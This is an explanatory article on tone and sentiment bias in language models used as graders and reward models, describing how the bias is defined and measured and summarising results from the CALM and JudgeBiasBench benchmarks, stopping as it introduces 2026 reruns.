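# Tone and mood bias in language models used as graders, and how to reduce it

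## What a language-model judge does and what counts as tone bias

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, either by scoring an answer or by picking the better of two. Tone bias is a systematic change in its verdicts caused by the emotion or attitude the text conveys (cheerful, angry, apologetic, confident) when the judge should not be grading tone. In the simplest case, the judge takes a point off a correct answer for sounding glum.

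LLM judges became common because the alternatives had clear limits. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU for machine translation, measure how closely an output's wording matches a reference text. This is a poor measure of quality for open questions, which have many good answers. Human graders can handle open questions, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

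### Scores, comparisons and reward models

Suppose a user asks which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11. Here are three answers with the same content:

- Neutral: "0.9 is greater than 0.11."
- Cheerful: "Wonderful news: 0.9 is greater than 0.11!"
- Regretful: "Regrettably, 0.9 is greater than 0.11."

In single-answer scoring, the judge receives the question and one answer. Its prompt might read, "Rate the answer below for correctness on a scale of 1 to 10. Explain briefly, then give the rating." The judge might reply, "The answer compares the two decimals correctly. Rating: 10." An unbiased judge gives all three versions the same rating.

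In pairwise comparison, the judge sees the question with two answers and picks the better one, usually with the option of declaring a tie. It should declare a tie between the cheerful and regretful versions. Zheng and colleagues point out that scoring answers separately can miss subtle differences between them, but that comparing pairs takes much more computation as answers are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers (10 answers make 45 pairs).

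A reward model takes a question and an answer and outputs a number instead of a written verdict. Developers train it on preference data and often use its scores to train other models. The scale of these scores is arbitrary. When Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, ran two reward models from the same series on ordinary answer pairs, the average gap between the better and the worse answer was 4.36 points for one model and 9.15 for the other. A half-point shift caused by tone can therefore only be interpreted by comparing it with the gaps that real differences in quality produce in the same model.

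These formats are not quite interchangeable. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, warn that an answer with a score of 5 may fail to beat an answer with a score of 4 when the judge sees them side by side, and that a judge can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. The format also affects how visible a tone bias is. A slight preference for cheerfulness could disappear on a ten-point scale, because an answer and its more cheerful version both round to 10, but still decide a comparison between otherwise equal answers. In a reward model, the same preference might add only a fraction of a point, but a model trained on those rewards can learn to gain that fraction on every answer.

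### Where the verdicts go

Much of the published measurement of AI systems now relies on these judges. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, describes automated evaluations as ones in which responses are graded by software, "often by an LLM". The network advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample and to check the grader for bias.

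In medicine, practice lags far behind that advice. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies. The judge only scored or compared outputs in 37 studies, provided a training signal in three, and was part of a system of several AI agents in the other nine. Forty-two studies used single-answer scoring. Thirty-six reported no bias testing. Tone is not among the eight bias dimensions the review lists, which include answer position, length and demographics.

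Safety work also relies on LLM judges. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tests how well they classify unsafe exchanges in real, emotionally charged conversations between people and AI companions. For less emotional material, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, has described probes that isolate each claim an AI system makes and use a language-model judge to check it against the cited source.

### Quality, attributes and context

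To call a verdict biased, one needs an account of what an unbiased verdict would depend on. Zhou and colleagues supply one for JudgeBiasBench, their benchmark of judge biases. A judge J receives an instruction I, a set of candidate answers R and a judgment context C, and it returns a signal s, such as a score or a ranking. Write Q(I, Rᵢ) for the task-related quality of answer Rᵢ under instruction I. Ideally the verdict is a function of those qualities and nothing else:

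J(I, R, C) = f({Q(I, Rᵢ)})

Real judges also respond to task-irrelevant attributes Zᵢ of each answer, such as its tone, length or formatting, and to stray cues in the context:

J(I, R, C) = f({Q(I, Rᵢ)}, {Zᵢ}, C)

Bias is then a systematic change in the verdict when Z or C varies and every Q stays fixed. The three answers about 0.9 and 0.11 were written so that every Q is the same. If the regretful version reliably scores lower, the difference in Z caused the lower score.

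"Reliably" matters here because LLM verdicts vary somewhat from run to run, even on identical input. One lost point therefore doesn't prove bias, and a judge whose scores vary equally in both directions is noisy but not biased.

The definition also separates bias from error. A judge makes an error when it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to estimate Q at all. In one of the benchmark's examples, an answer claims that the square root of 36 is 7, "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". A judge that prefers this to the correct answer has missed a mistake, which can happen without tone or formatting misleading it. Some earlier benchmarks counted such cases as bias, which makes it harder to identify the cause. Fixing this kind of error takes a reference answer or a more capable model, but a judge that can do the arithmetic and still marks down the sad version has a different problem.

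It can be hard to tell from a single verdict whether a judge was swayed by tone or made an ordinary error. JudgeBiasBench illustrates sentiment bias with a correct answer written in a regretful tone and a reply that says it is wonderful and exciting that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. A judge that picks the second reply may have been swayed by the cheerful tone or may have got the arithmetic wrong. To find out which, an evaluator can give the same judge the same two claims without the emotional wording, and attribute the error to tone only if the judge gets that version right.

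The definition's ideal formula, read literally, drops C altogether, yet the prompt around an answer usually contains the grading criteria, which a judge should respond to. The formula makes sense if the criteria count towards Q and C covers only the remaining context. A person must also define Q, by deciding what earns credit on the task, before anyone can call an attribute irrelevant.

Emotion can reach a judge through either of the extra terms. It can be a property Z of the answer, like the word "Regrettably" above, or it can be in the surrounding prompt, as part of C, such as a user's furious message earlier in the conversation, a note that the student has just lost a parent, or a despairing essay that the judge graded just before. This surrounding material is usually called affective context. "Mood" is a convenient shorthand for it and doesn't imply that the model has or lacks feelings.

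The text around an answer can affect its grade even when the judge is told to grade only the answer, because the model receives everything as one stretch of text. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the judgment as the model's output given x ⊕ C, where x is the item being evaluated, C is the prompt template with any conversation history, and ⊕ means that the software joins them together. Headings and delimiters mark where the answer starts and stops, but nothing in the mechanism forces the model to ignore the text outside them.

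JudgeBiasBench covers mainly the first route. It lists sentiment among the attributes of the answer, along with assertiveness (a preference for "undoubtedly" over hedged wording). Its two context biases concern majority opinion and a fake pause for thought. Emotional context fits the formula but is not among the benchmark's twelve bias types.

### When tone belongs to the task

Because Q depends on the instruction, the same sentence can be irrelevant in one task and central in another. A judge should not give a proof extra marks for enthusiasm, but it should consider tone when grading a reply to someone in mourning.

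In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied grading in which tone is part of what is being judged. One question in their rubrics is whether a response expresses "warmth, compassion, concern, or similar feelings" towards the person seeking help, and another is how far the supporter dismissed that person's emotions. A change of tone should therefore change the score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. Its median weighted kappa with them was 0.60, compared with 0.58 among the experts themselves, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement varied widely between questions, though. The experts agreed well on whether a reply tried to explore the seeker's experiences (0.76) but poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of them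 (0.29).

Most real tasks mix the two situations. Anthropic's guidance on honesty for its Claude models includes the example of a user whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude could point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the user's grief reflects how much they cared, without claiming that nothing could have been done. A sensible rubric for that reply would have at least two criteria, accuracy and compassion, and warmth should raise only the compassion mark. If a judge gives a false reply accuracy marks because it is warm, that is tone bias, even though tone is a legitimate basis for the compassion mark.

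So a judge shouldn't ignore tone entirely. A rough test is whether the person who set the task would want different grades for two versions of an answer that differ only in tone. Many prompts leave this undecided. The default comparison prompt that Zheng and colleagues published lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, and the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names as factors to disregard. It doesn't mention tone, and a judge could plausibly count cheerfulness as a kind of helpfulness. With a prompt like that, some apparent tone bias is due to the incomplete rubric.

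### The human findings behind the vocabulary

Much of the terminology for tone bias comes from earlier psychological research on affect and judgment. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines affect as a quality of "goodness" or "badness" that can be either a feeling state or a positive or negative quality of a stimulus. This section uses only the second sense, which applies easily to text.

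The affect heuristic is the habit of letting an overall good or bad impression stand in for a more specific judgment. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) started from the observation that the riskier people think a hazard is, the less beneficial they think it is. It proposed that both ratings come from one feeling about the hazard. In their second study, Finucane and colleagues gave participants information designed to make an item such as nuclear power seem more or less favourable overall, and the ratings of risk and benefit shifted accordingly. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a later replication, again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and benefit, across three technologies.

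Mood as information is the idea that people use their current mood as evidence about whatever they are judging. In Schwarz and Clore's *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), 61 undergraduates described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail before rating their satisfaction with life. In a second experiment, 84 participants took part in telephone interviews on sunny or rainy days. Pleasant weather tended to raise their ratings, but not if the interviewer had first asked about the weather. That question changed what participants attributed their mood to without changing the mood itself.

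This second line of work has its critics. *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"*, on the blog Replication Index, calls the evidence for the claims in a later chapter on such judgments weak and biased. It is probably safer to rely on this research for the concept than for the size of the effect.

In 1920, Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which one favourable impression influences ratings that ought to be separate, as when a likeable employee also gets high marks for punctuality. A language-model judge would show the same effect if it gave a false answer good marks for accuracy because the answer was warm.

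Research on human judgment also suggests remedies. One is to give people time to think. Finucane and colleagues found that time pressure strengthened the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit, which suggests that people rely less on affect when they can deliberate. The weather question suggests another remedy, which is to draw people's attention to the source of their mood. Blind marking instead hides distracting information, usually the candidate's name, from the examiner. The closest equivalents to blind marking for an LLM judge are to remove emotional context from the prompt or to restate the answer in neutral words before grading.

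None of this shows that language models make errors for the same reasons people do. Both show position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the order, but Zheng and colleagues suspected that in models it comes from the training data or from an architecture that processes text from left to right, neither of which has a counterpart in a human examiner. A remedy that works for people may therefore fail for models. On the mood-as-information account, the weather question works because a person has a feeling and can attribute it to its real cause. Warning an LLM judge about the angry message above the answer only adds text to the prompt, and we would need an experiment to find out whether it helps.

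## How tone bias is measured

To measure tone bias, researchers change the tone of an answer, leave its content alone, and see whether the verdict changes. The usual method is the paired rewrite, which compares two versions of one answer that have the same content and a different tone. It goes like this:

1. Choose answers of known quality, usually pairs in which one answer is better than the other.
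2. Have a language model rewrite one of the answers in a new tone.
3. Check that the rewrite still means the same thing.
4. Give the judge the original and the rewritten version in separate prompts.
5. Compare the two verdicts. Then run the original a second time, to see how often the verdict changes without any change of tone.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, used this method in CALM, a benchmark of twelve judge biases. For the tone test, they had GPT-4-Turbo write two answers to each mathematics or science question. Both answers had to be factually correct, complete and about equally long, but the worse one had to lack clarity and coherence. They then told GPT-4-Turbo to rewrite an answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful while keeping its length and conclusion.

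In one example, the question is whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Both answers are no, but the better one explains why in plain prose, while the worse one is chatty and describes words as "buddies hanging out on a page". Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the plain answer. After GPT-4-Turbo rewrote that answer in an angry tone ("Get it right!"), Claude switched to the chatty one. It still described the angry answer as more precise, but said that the tone might put some users off.

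The example also shows how hard it is to get the first step right. The plain answer says that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet, but it comes before both "lever" and "litter". The angry version repeats the mistake, so the comparison is still fair, but Claude called the answer accurate both times. The worse answer was also jokey from the start, so the pair already differed in tone before any edits. "Known quality" here means only the quality that GPT-4-Turbo was told to produce. JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, starts instead from pairs that people have already ranked.

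### Robustness rate and consistency rate

Let D be the set of test items. For item i, write yᵢ for the judge's first verdict, ŷᵢ for its verdict after the change of tone, and y′ᵢ for its verdict when it sees the unchanged item again. Ye and colleagues define the robustness rate (RR) and the consistency rate (CR) as

RR = (1/|D|) Σᵢ 𝟙(yᵢ = ŷᵢ)

CR = (1/|D|) Σᵢ 𝟙(yᵢ = y′ᵢ)

where 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that survive the change of tone, and the consistency rate is the share that survive plain repetition. The second figure matters because Ye and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that lets the output vary from run to run.

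GPT-4-Turbo had a robustness rate of 0.653 in the tone test and a consistency rate of 0.990. On 500 pairs, that means about 174 changed verdicts after the change of tone, against about 5 from repetition alone. So chance explains very little of the effect. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract one from the other and call the result the excess:

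E = CR − RR = 0.990 − 0.653 = 0.337

The excess is roughly zero for a judge that ignores tone, no matter how erratic the judge is. The excess can slightly understate an erratic judge's bias, because a random change sometimes cancels out a change caused by tone.

The figure of 500 comes from CALM's tables. Lukassen and colleagues, who reran its tests with newer models, count 150 items in the tone test, most in eight versions (four tones, each applied to either answer), for a total of 1,193 prompts. With 1,193 prompts, the same rates mean about 414 changed verdicts versus 12. Because versions of the same question are not independent evidence, Lukassen and colleagues resample whole items when they calculate confidence intervals.

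If tone has no effect, a prompt with an emotional answer is equivalent to another repetition of the original. The significance test therefore shuffles at random which verdict on each item counts as the repetition and recomputes the excess. It repeats this 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled excess is at least as large as the real one. A significant excess can still be tiny, so a judge is called biased only if the lower end of the 95% interval is above 0.05, or five wrong reactions per 100 prompts beyond chance.

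The robustness rate doesn't show whether a grader favors or penalizes emotional wording. GPT-4-Turbo's 0.653 is the average of eight rates, one for each version. The average was 0.39 when the emotional wording was on the better answer and 0.91 when it was on the worse answer, so the verdict changed 61% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. This looks like a bias against emotional wording.

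The robustness rate also doesn't show whether a changed verdict was a mistake. If a judge first picks the worse answer and the change of tone leads it to pick the better one, its robustness rate falls even though its verdict has improved. Zhou and colleagues criticise CALM for this, since a measure that doesn't use the correct answer can't separate bias from ordinary error. Ye and colleagues also define accuracy before and after the change, which does use the correct answers, but they report the tone test mainly as a robustness rate.

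A judge that always picks the first answer would score a perfect 1.0 on both rates. It would also look accurate in CALM, because CALM's data always show the better answer first, as Lukassen and colleagues noticed. In their rerun, they put the better answer first in only half of the items.

### Bias sensitivity rate

JudgeBiasBench uses a metric that depends on the correct answer. Write y*ᵢ for the answer that people preferred. The bias sensitivity rate (BSR) is

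BSR = Σᵢ 𝟙(yᵢ = y*ᵢ and ŷᵢ ≠ y*ᵢ) / Σᵢ 𝟙(yᵢ = y*ᵢ)

If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right, and 8 of those 80 verdicts become wrong after the rewrite, the rate is 10%. The 20 pairs the judge initially got wrong don't count, which keeps most ordinary errors out of the rate.

The bias sensitivity rate has no baseline from repeated judging. Suppose a judge ignores tone and has a 90% chance of picking the right answer on any pair. Of its initially correct verdicts, 10% will be wrong the second time, so its bias sensitivity rate will be 10% even though it has no tone bias.

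Zhou and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They count the verdicts that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, then compare the two counts with McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data. If the changes were pure noise, the counts should be about equal. They were 1,087 and 118 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 384 and 291 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both differences are too large to be chance, but Claude's net loss is only 93 verdicts out of 4,504, or about 2%, while its bias sensitivity rate is 10.2%. These counts cover all twelve biases together, so they don't give the noise level for tone. Also, not every change from wrong to right is noise, because a rewrite can push a judge towards the better answer.

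### A signed test

Lukassen and colleagues point out that a judge that rewards a cue goes wrong only when the cue is in the worse answer, and a judge that penalizes it goes wrong only when the cue is in the better one. For cues that a judge might either reward or penalize, such as emotional tone, they therefore put the cue in each answer in turn.

In this invented example, three judges each compare 100 pairs, and each picks the better answer 80 times when the wording is neutral. The table shows how often they pick it after a rewrite in a cheerful tone. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the changes of verdict in a cell are in the same direction.

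| Judge | Both neutral | Better answer cheerful | Worse answer cheerful | Both cheerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cheerfulness | 80 | 90 | 60 | 80 |
| Dislikes cheerfulness | 80 | 60 | 90 | 80 |
| Distracted by it | 80 | 65 | 65 | 60 |

Taking the two middle conditions together, 30 of 200 verdicts change for every judge, so all three have a robustness rate of 0.85. To separate them, ask how much cheerfulness helps the answer that has it. Let B be the number of times the judge picks the better answer when that answer is cheerful, and W the number when the worse answer is cheerful. With N for the neutral result, the cheerful answer gains B − N verdicts in the first case and N − W in the second. The average is

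s = (B − W) / 2

This gives +15 for the first judge, −15 for the second and 0 for the third. The last column, where both answers are cheerful, shows the third judge's problem. A like or dislike of cheerfulness applies to both answers and cancels out, so the result returns to 80. The distracted judge falls to 60 because emotional wording makes it worse at telling the answers apart, without making it favour either.

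Tone bias is easier to detect when the two answers are nearly equal in quality. If a judge picks the better answer 99 times out of 100 with neutral wording, making that answer cheerful can raise the rate by only one point, even if the judge favors cheerfulness. Results from datasets with different gaps in quality therefore aren't directly comparable. Ye and colleagues suggest these gaps as one reason why most of the biases they tested looked weaker on their factual questions than on pairs drawn from preference datasets. It is also best to run every pair in both orders, so that position bias isn't mistaken for a reaction to tone.

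Some judges, such as the eight "typed decision models" that Lukassen and colleagues tested, return a probability for each answer. For these, the signed measure is the average change in the probability of the answer with the emotional wording. It picks up shifts too small to reverse a verdict. Lukassen and colleagues compare it with a noise floor, the average distance the probability moves when the model gets the same prompt again.

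### How JudgeBiasBench's design affects its results

For its tone test, JudgeBiasBench began with 500 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of human preferences. Gemini 2.0 Flash removed emotional wording from the better answer and added it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each rewritten pair, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the 397 pairs on which it still agreed with the human label.

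Both choices probably make some judges look more robust than they are. This is an inference from how Zhou and colleagues built the test; they don't report it.

The JudgeBiasBench test roughly corresponds to the fourth column of the table above, in which only the worse answer is cheerful. The judge that likes cheerfulness loses 20 of its 80 correct verdicts there, a bias sensitivity rate of 25%. The judge that dislikes cheerfulness loses none and gets a perfect score, although its bias is equally strong. This matters because most of the judges in CALM seemed to dislike emotional wording. A low rate on JudgeBiasBench is therefore good evidence that a judge doesn't reward emotion, but very weak evidence about whether it penalizes emotion.

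Zhou and colleagues had a good reason to add the filter, since a rewrite can accidentally make the worse answer better, but it may also have removed pairs that mislead a strong judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did the filtering, is itself an LLM judge. It could have disagreed with the human label on the 103 discarded pairs because the content had changed, because it would have disagreed about the original pair too, or because the emotional wording affected its judgment. Discarding pairs for the last reason would make the test easier for other strong judges, especially Gemini models. People could check this by reading the discarded pairs and sorting them by reason.

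### Measuring scores

Direction is easier to see in single-answer scoring. The evaluator subtracts the score of the original from the score of the rewrite and averages over many answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, define bias in this way. Let x be a prompt with a question and an answer, s(x) its score from 1 to 10, and T a rewrite that preserves the content. An unbiased judge satisfies

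E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where E is the expected value. They made one version of each answer that should raise the score and one that should lower it, so the two effects can't hide each other. An average can still mislead. If a sad tone adds a point to half the answers and takes a point off the other half, the mean change is zero, so it helps to report the spread as well.

Correlation with trusted scores is another common measure. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) used it to test changes to the judge's prompt, such as the order of the scores in the rubric, while leaving the answers alone. Correlation alone would be a poor measure of tone bias. If every answer in a test is sad and the judge takes exactly one point off each, their order stays the same and the correlation doesn't change. The paper also reported how often each score occurred, which would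 reveal the missing point.

For reward models, the useful measure is the gap between the scores of the better and the worse answer. The nine biases that Zhou and colleagues could test on reward models reduced the average gap from 4.36 points on ordinary pairs to 4.01 in one model, and from 9.15 to 8.54 in another. In an older model by the same developer, the gap fell much more, from 8.23 to 5.76.

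### Length and altered content

A difference in scores isolates tone bias only if the rewrite changed nothing but the tone, and rewrites often change more. Emotional wording adds length, and judges tend to react to length. If the cheerful version of an answer is 20% longer, a higher score could come from its tone or its length.

CALM's rewriting prompt specifies that the length should stay the same. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) is stricter in its edits of scientific sentences and sets a percentage limit on the change in length. JudgeBiasBench is looser. It excludes pairs in which the worse answer is more than twice as long as the better one, but applies this limit when sampling the pairs, before the rewriting. A simple extra control is to have the same model write a neutral version of the same length and compare the emotional version with that. This also removes any effect of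 the rewriting itself, such as a judge's preference for a particular model's prose.

Changes to content are harder to catch. A fearful rewrite of medical advice might add a warning, and an apologetic one might add "I could be wrong about this", which lowers the answer's stated confidence. A judge that scores either rewrite differently from the original may be grading correctly. The rewriting prompt in *BiasScope* (2026) asks for the same core content but allows small changes that improve clarity and persuasiveness, and most rubrics reward clarity. *VoirDire* (2026) notes that the rewrites in an older benchmark, which were supposed to add only formatting or references, can also rephrase or expand the answer. Zhou and colleagues found an extreme case in their training data, where a request for attractive formatting turned the worse of two replies into a guide that was better than the other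 reply.

So someone has to check that the edits preserve the meaning. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* uses a model from a different family than the one that wrote the edits to answer narrow questions, such as whether the facts are identical and whether the claim still covers the same cases. For a tone test, this seems safer than the JudgeBiasBench filter, which asks a model which answer is better, because the bias under study can affect that judgment. But a tone test would have to drop one of the checks, which requires both sentences to be equally formal and equally hedged, because it changes such things on purpose.

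Human checks are better still, but they tend to be small. Two annotators checked 12 of JudgeBiasBench's tone pairs and found that the rewrite had worked and preserved the order of quality in all 12. This is encouraging, but a sample of 12 could show no failures even if the true failure rate were about one in five.

Benchmarks use the same label for different things, so it also helps to read the instructions given to the rewriting model. In CALM, "sentiment" means cheerful, sad, angry or fearful wording. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the positive version for sentiment adds "objective, neutral, and scholarly terms". A judge that prefers this version may be favoring academic vocabulary, so the result is weak evidence of how it would score a cheerful answer.

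## Emotional wording in the answer being judged

Language-model judges seem to react most strongly to tone when a good answer sounds upset. In 2024, Ye and colleagues ran CALM's tone test on six judges. Rewriting an answer's tone changed between 20% of verdicts for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo, robustness rate 0.804) and 35% for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B (robustness rate 0.651). When the judges saw the same pair again without the rewrite, at most 3% of verdicts changed (consistency rates of 0.97 or higher).

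### CALM's results for six judges from 2024

The table splits those rates by emotion and by which answer carried it. Each figure is the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

| Judge | Better answer cheerful | Better answer sad | Better answer angry | Better answer fearful | Worse answer emotional (mean of four tones) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80 | 66 | 64 | 64 | 92 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 68 | 27 | 37 | 25 | 91 |
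| GPT-4o | 73 | 34 | 24 | 36 | 98 |
| GLM-4 | 77 | 31 | 38 | 27 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 97 |
| Qwen2-72B | 73 | 31 | 28 | 24 | 91 |

When the better answer sounded sad, angry or fearful, every judge except ChatGPT changed between 62% and 76% of its verdicts. When the worse answer sounded that way instead, no judge changed more than 13%. Accuracy typically fell when the better answer became emotional and tended to rise when the worse one did. Ye and colleagues conclude that the judges tend to prefer answers without emotional content.

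Both answers in each pair were supposed to be correct, so in these figures an angry tone outweighed only an advantage in clarity. Ye and colleagues didn't test whether anger would also make these judges prefer a false answer to a true one.

Some of the judge's reaction may be reasonable, since its instructions covered helpfulness but not tone. A person with a homework question might prefer a rambling explanation to an angry one. That argument works much less well for sadness and fear, which don't insult the reader but counted against the better answer about as much as anger did.

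Another possibility is that the rewriting itself made the better answer less clear, whatever the emotion. CALM has no neutral rewrite to check this, but the cheerful version can serve as a rough control, since GPT-4-Turbo produced it with the same prompt. On average across the six judges, the cheerful rewrite changed 28% of verdicts and the other three changed about 65%. Rewriting as such therefore probably explains less than half of the effect of the negative tones. (This could be too generous to the judges' critics if cheerfulness won back some verdicts that the rewriting had lost.)

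### Which emotions matter most

Cheerful wording hurt the better answer least for all six judges. Ye and colleagues report that fear had the largest effect, but it changed only slightly more verdicts on average (66%) than sadness or anger (64% each), and the order varied by judge. GPT-4o reacted most to anger, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reacted about equally to all three. The data support a difference between cheerfulness and the negative emotions, but not a ranking of the negative emotions.

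Cheerful wording in the better answer still changed 39% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts. For answers to mathematics and science questions, an unemotional tone was safest with these judges.

### Why ChatGPT looked the most robust

ChatGPT was the weakest model in the group but had the best robustness rate. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the most advanced model is not always the most reliable judge. The result may instead reflect ChatGPT's tendency to pick whichever answer comes first.

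The better answer always came first in CALM, so a judge that favors the first answer would stick with it even if it sounded furious. Zhou and colleagues' results on JudgeBiasBench give good reason to think GPT-3.5 Turbo favors the first answer. It chose correctly about 83% of the time on the two sets of pairs that they describe as placing the better answer first, and between 57% and 70% of the time on the other ten sets. When they moved the better answer from first to second, 53% of its correct verdicts became wrong.

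Nobody seems to have separated the two effects for ChatGPT in CALM's original data, so this remains an inference. But it makes the 0.804 figure poor evidence that a weaker model is less sensitive to tone.

### Tone compared with length

Using the same kind of question, Ye and colleagues also tested whether judges favour longer answers. The judges' robustness rates were between 0.884 and 0.977, much higher than for tone, so tone looks like the more serious problem.

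The two tests aren't directly comparable, though, because GPT-4-Turbo padded only the worse answer in the length test. In the tone results where the worse answer was emotional, the judges kept 91% to 98% of their verdicts, much the same as with padding. Tone stands out in CALM because of its effect when the better answer is emotional, and the original length test has no equivalent case.

### JudgeBiasBench's results

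The next table shows bias sensitivity rates from JudgeBiasBench, meaning the share of correct verdicts that each judge lost after the answers were rewritten. In the rewritten tone pairs, only the worse answer sounds emotional. The table also includes Zhou and colleagues' tests for assertiveness, where the worse answer sounds certain, and sycophancy, where it agrees with or flatters the user. "Clean accuracy" is how often the judge chose correctly on the tone pairs before rewriting.

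| Judge | Clean accuracy (%) | Sentiment (%) | Assertiveness (%) | Sycophancy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 83.6 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 11.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 6.7 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| o4-mini | 81.9 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.0 | 10.6 | 17.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.7 | 12.3 | 23.3 | 27.6 |
| Selene-1-Mini | 74.6 | 20.6 | 43.8 | 30.0 |
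| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.7 | 22.3 | 35.3 | 39.7 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 49.6 | 23.9 | 26.3 | 38.8 |
| Auto-J-13B | 66.2 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 50.3 |
| Prometheus-7B | 65.2 | 51.4 | 68.4 | 45.4 |

Across the seven reward models, rates ranged from 4.7% to 14.9% for sentiment, 6.3% to 28.1% for assertiveness, and 10.5% to 20.5% for sycophancy.

The low rates are based on only a few changed verdicts. Kimi-K2-Instruct judged about 332 of the 397 tone pairs correctly at first, so its 3.0% rate means about 10 verdicts changed. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 18 changed. The 95% intervals are roughly 1.6% to 5.4% for Kimi and 3.5% to 8.5% for Claude. These overlap, so the order at the top of the table is uncertain. Some of the changes may also be ordinary variation between runs. Prometheus-7B lost about 133 of its 259 correct verdicts, and its gap from the other two judges is far too large to be explained by small counts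 or variation between runs.

Prometheus, Auto-J, JudgeLM and Selene, all trained specifically to judge text, were more sensitive to tone than any of the general-purpose models except GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this training encourages judges to rely on superficial features. They also credit reasoning ability for the low rates of Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, although Kimi, which they don't count as a reasoning model, had the lowest rate.

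Assertiveness misled all 18 judges, including the reward models, more often than emotion did, and sycophancy misled 16 of them more often. So a worse answer seems more likely to mislead these judges if it sounds confident than if it sounds excited. However, the three tests used different pairs, and the rewriting didn't always work. In a human check of 16 sycophancy pairs, only 81% had become sycophantic, so the sycophancy rates may be too low.

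### Accuracy and robustness

A judge can be accurate on ordinary pairs and still be easily swayed by tone. Before the rewriting, Prometheus-7B was slightly more accurate on the tone pairs than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (65.2% against 62.7%), but it was more than four times as sensitive to the emotional wording.

Zhou and colleagues make the same point with two reward models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The models' clean accuracy over all biases is almost identical, at 83.1% and 83.0%, but their overall bias sensitivity rates are 23.3% and 11.4%. For tone alone, the first model's rate is still nearly twice the second's, at 8.6% and 4.7%, but the difference is only about a dozen verdicts.

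The four most accurate judges in the table are also the four least sensitive to tone. But someone choosing between two judges with similar accuracy can't assume they handle tone equally well.

### Why the two benchmarks don't show progress over time

It is tempting to put the two sets of results in order of date. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 34% of its verdicts after a change of tone, and in the 2026 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 5.5% of its correct ones. This looks like a big improvement, but almost everything about the two tests is different:

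- **The judges.** GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only one in both.
- **The data.** CALM's pairs differ mainly in clarity, and JudgeBiasBench uses pairs that people ranked.
- **The direction.** Most of the changed verdicts in CALM came from emotional wording in the better answer, which JudgeBiasBench doesn't test.
- **The metric.** CALM counts every changed verdict, and JudgeBiasBench counts only new mistakes.

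The choice of which answer to make emotional could by itself produce most of the apparent improvement. In CALM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed only about 3% of its verdicts when the worse answer was emotional, which is lower than its successor's 5.5% on JudgeBiasBench.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's results show how much the test setup can matter. With emotional wording in the worse answer, the model changed about 8% of its verdicts in CALM and lost 22.3% of its correct verdicts on JudgeBiasBench. This gap probably reflects differences between the tests rather than a change in the model. The answers in JudgeBiasBench were closer in quality, Zhou and colleagues edited both answers at once, and the model's habit of favoring the first answer protected the better one in CALM.

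### Judges released in 2026

To find out whether judges had improved, Lukassen and colleagues ran CALM's tone prompts in October 2026 on two models from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and on five newer LLM judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tested the eight typed decision models, which give probabilities instead of text.

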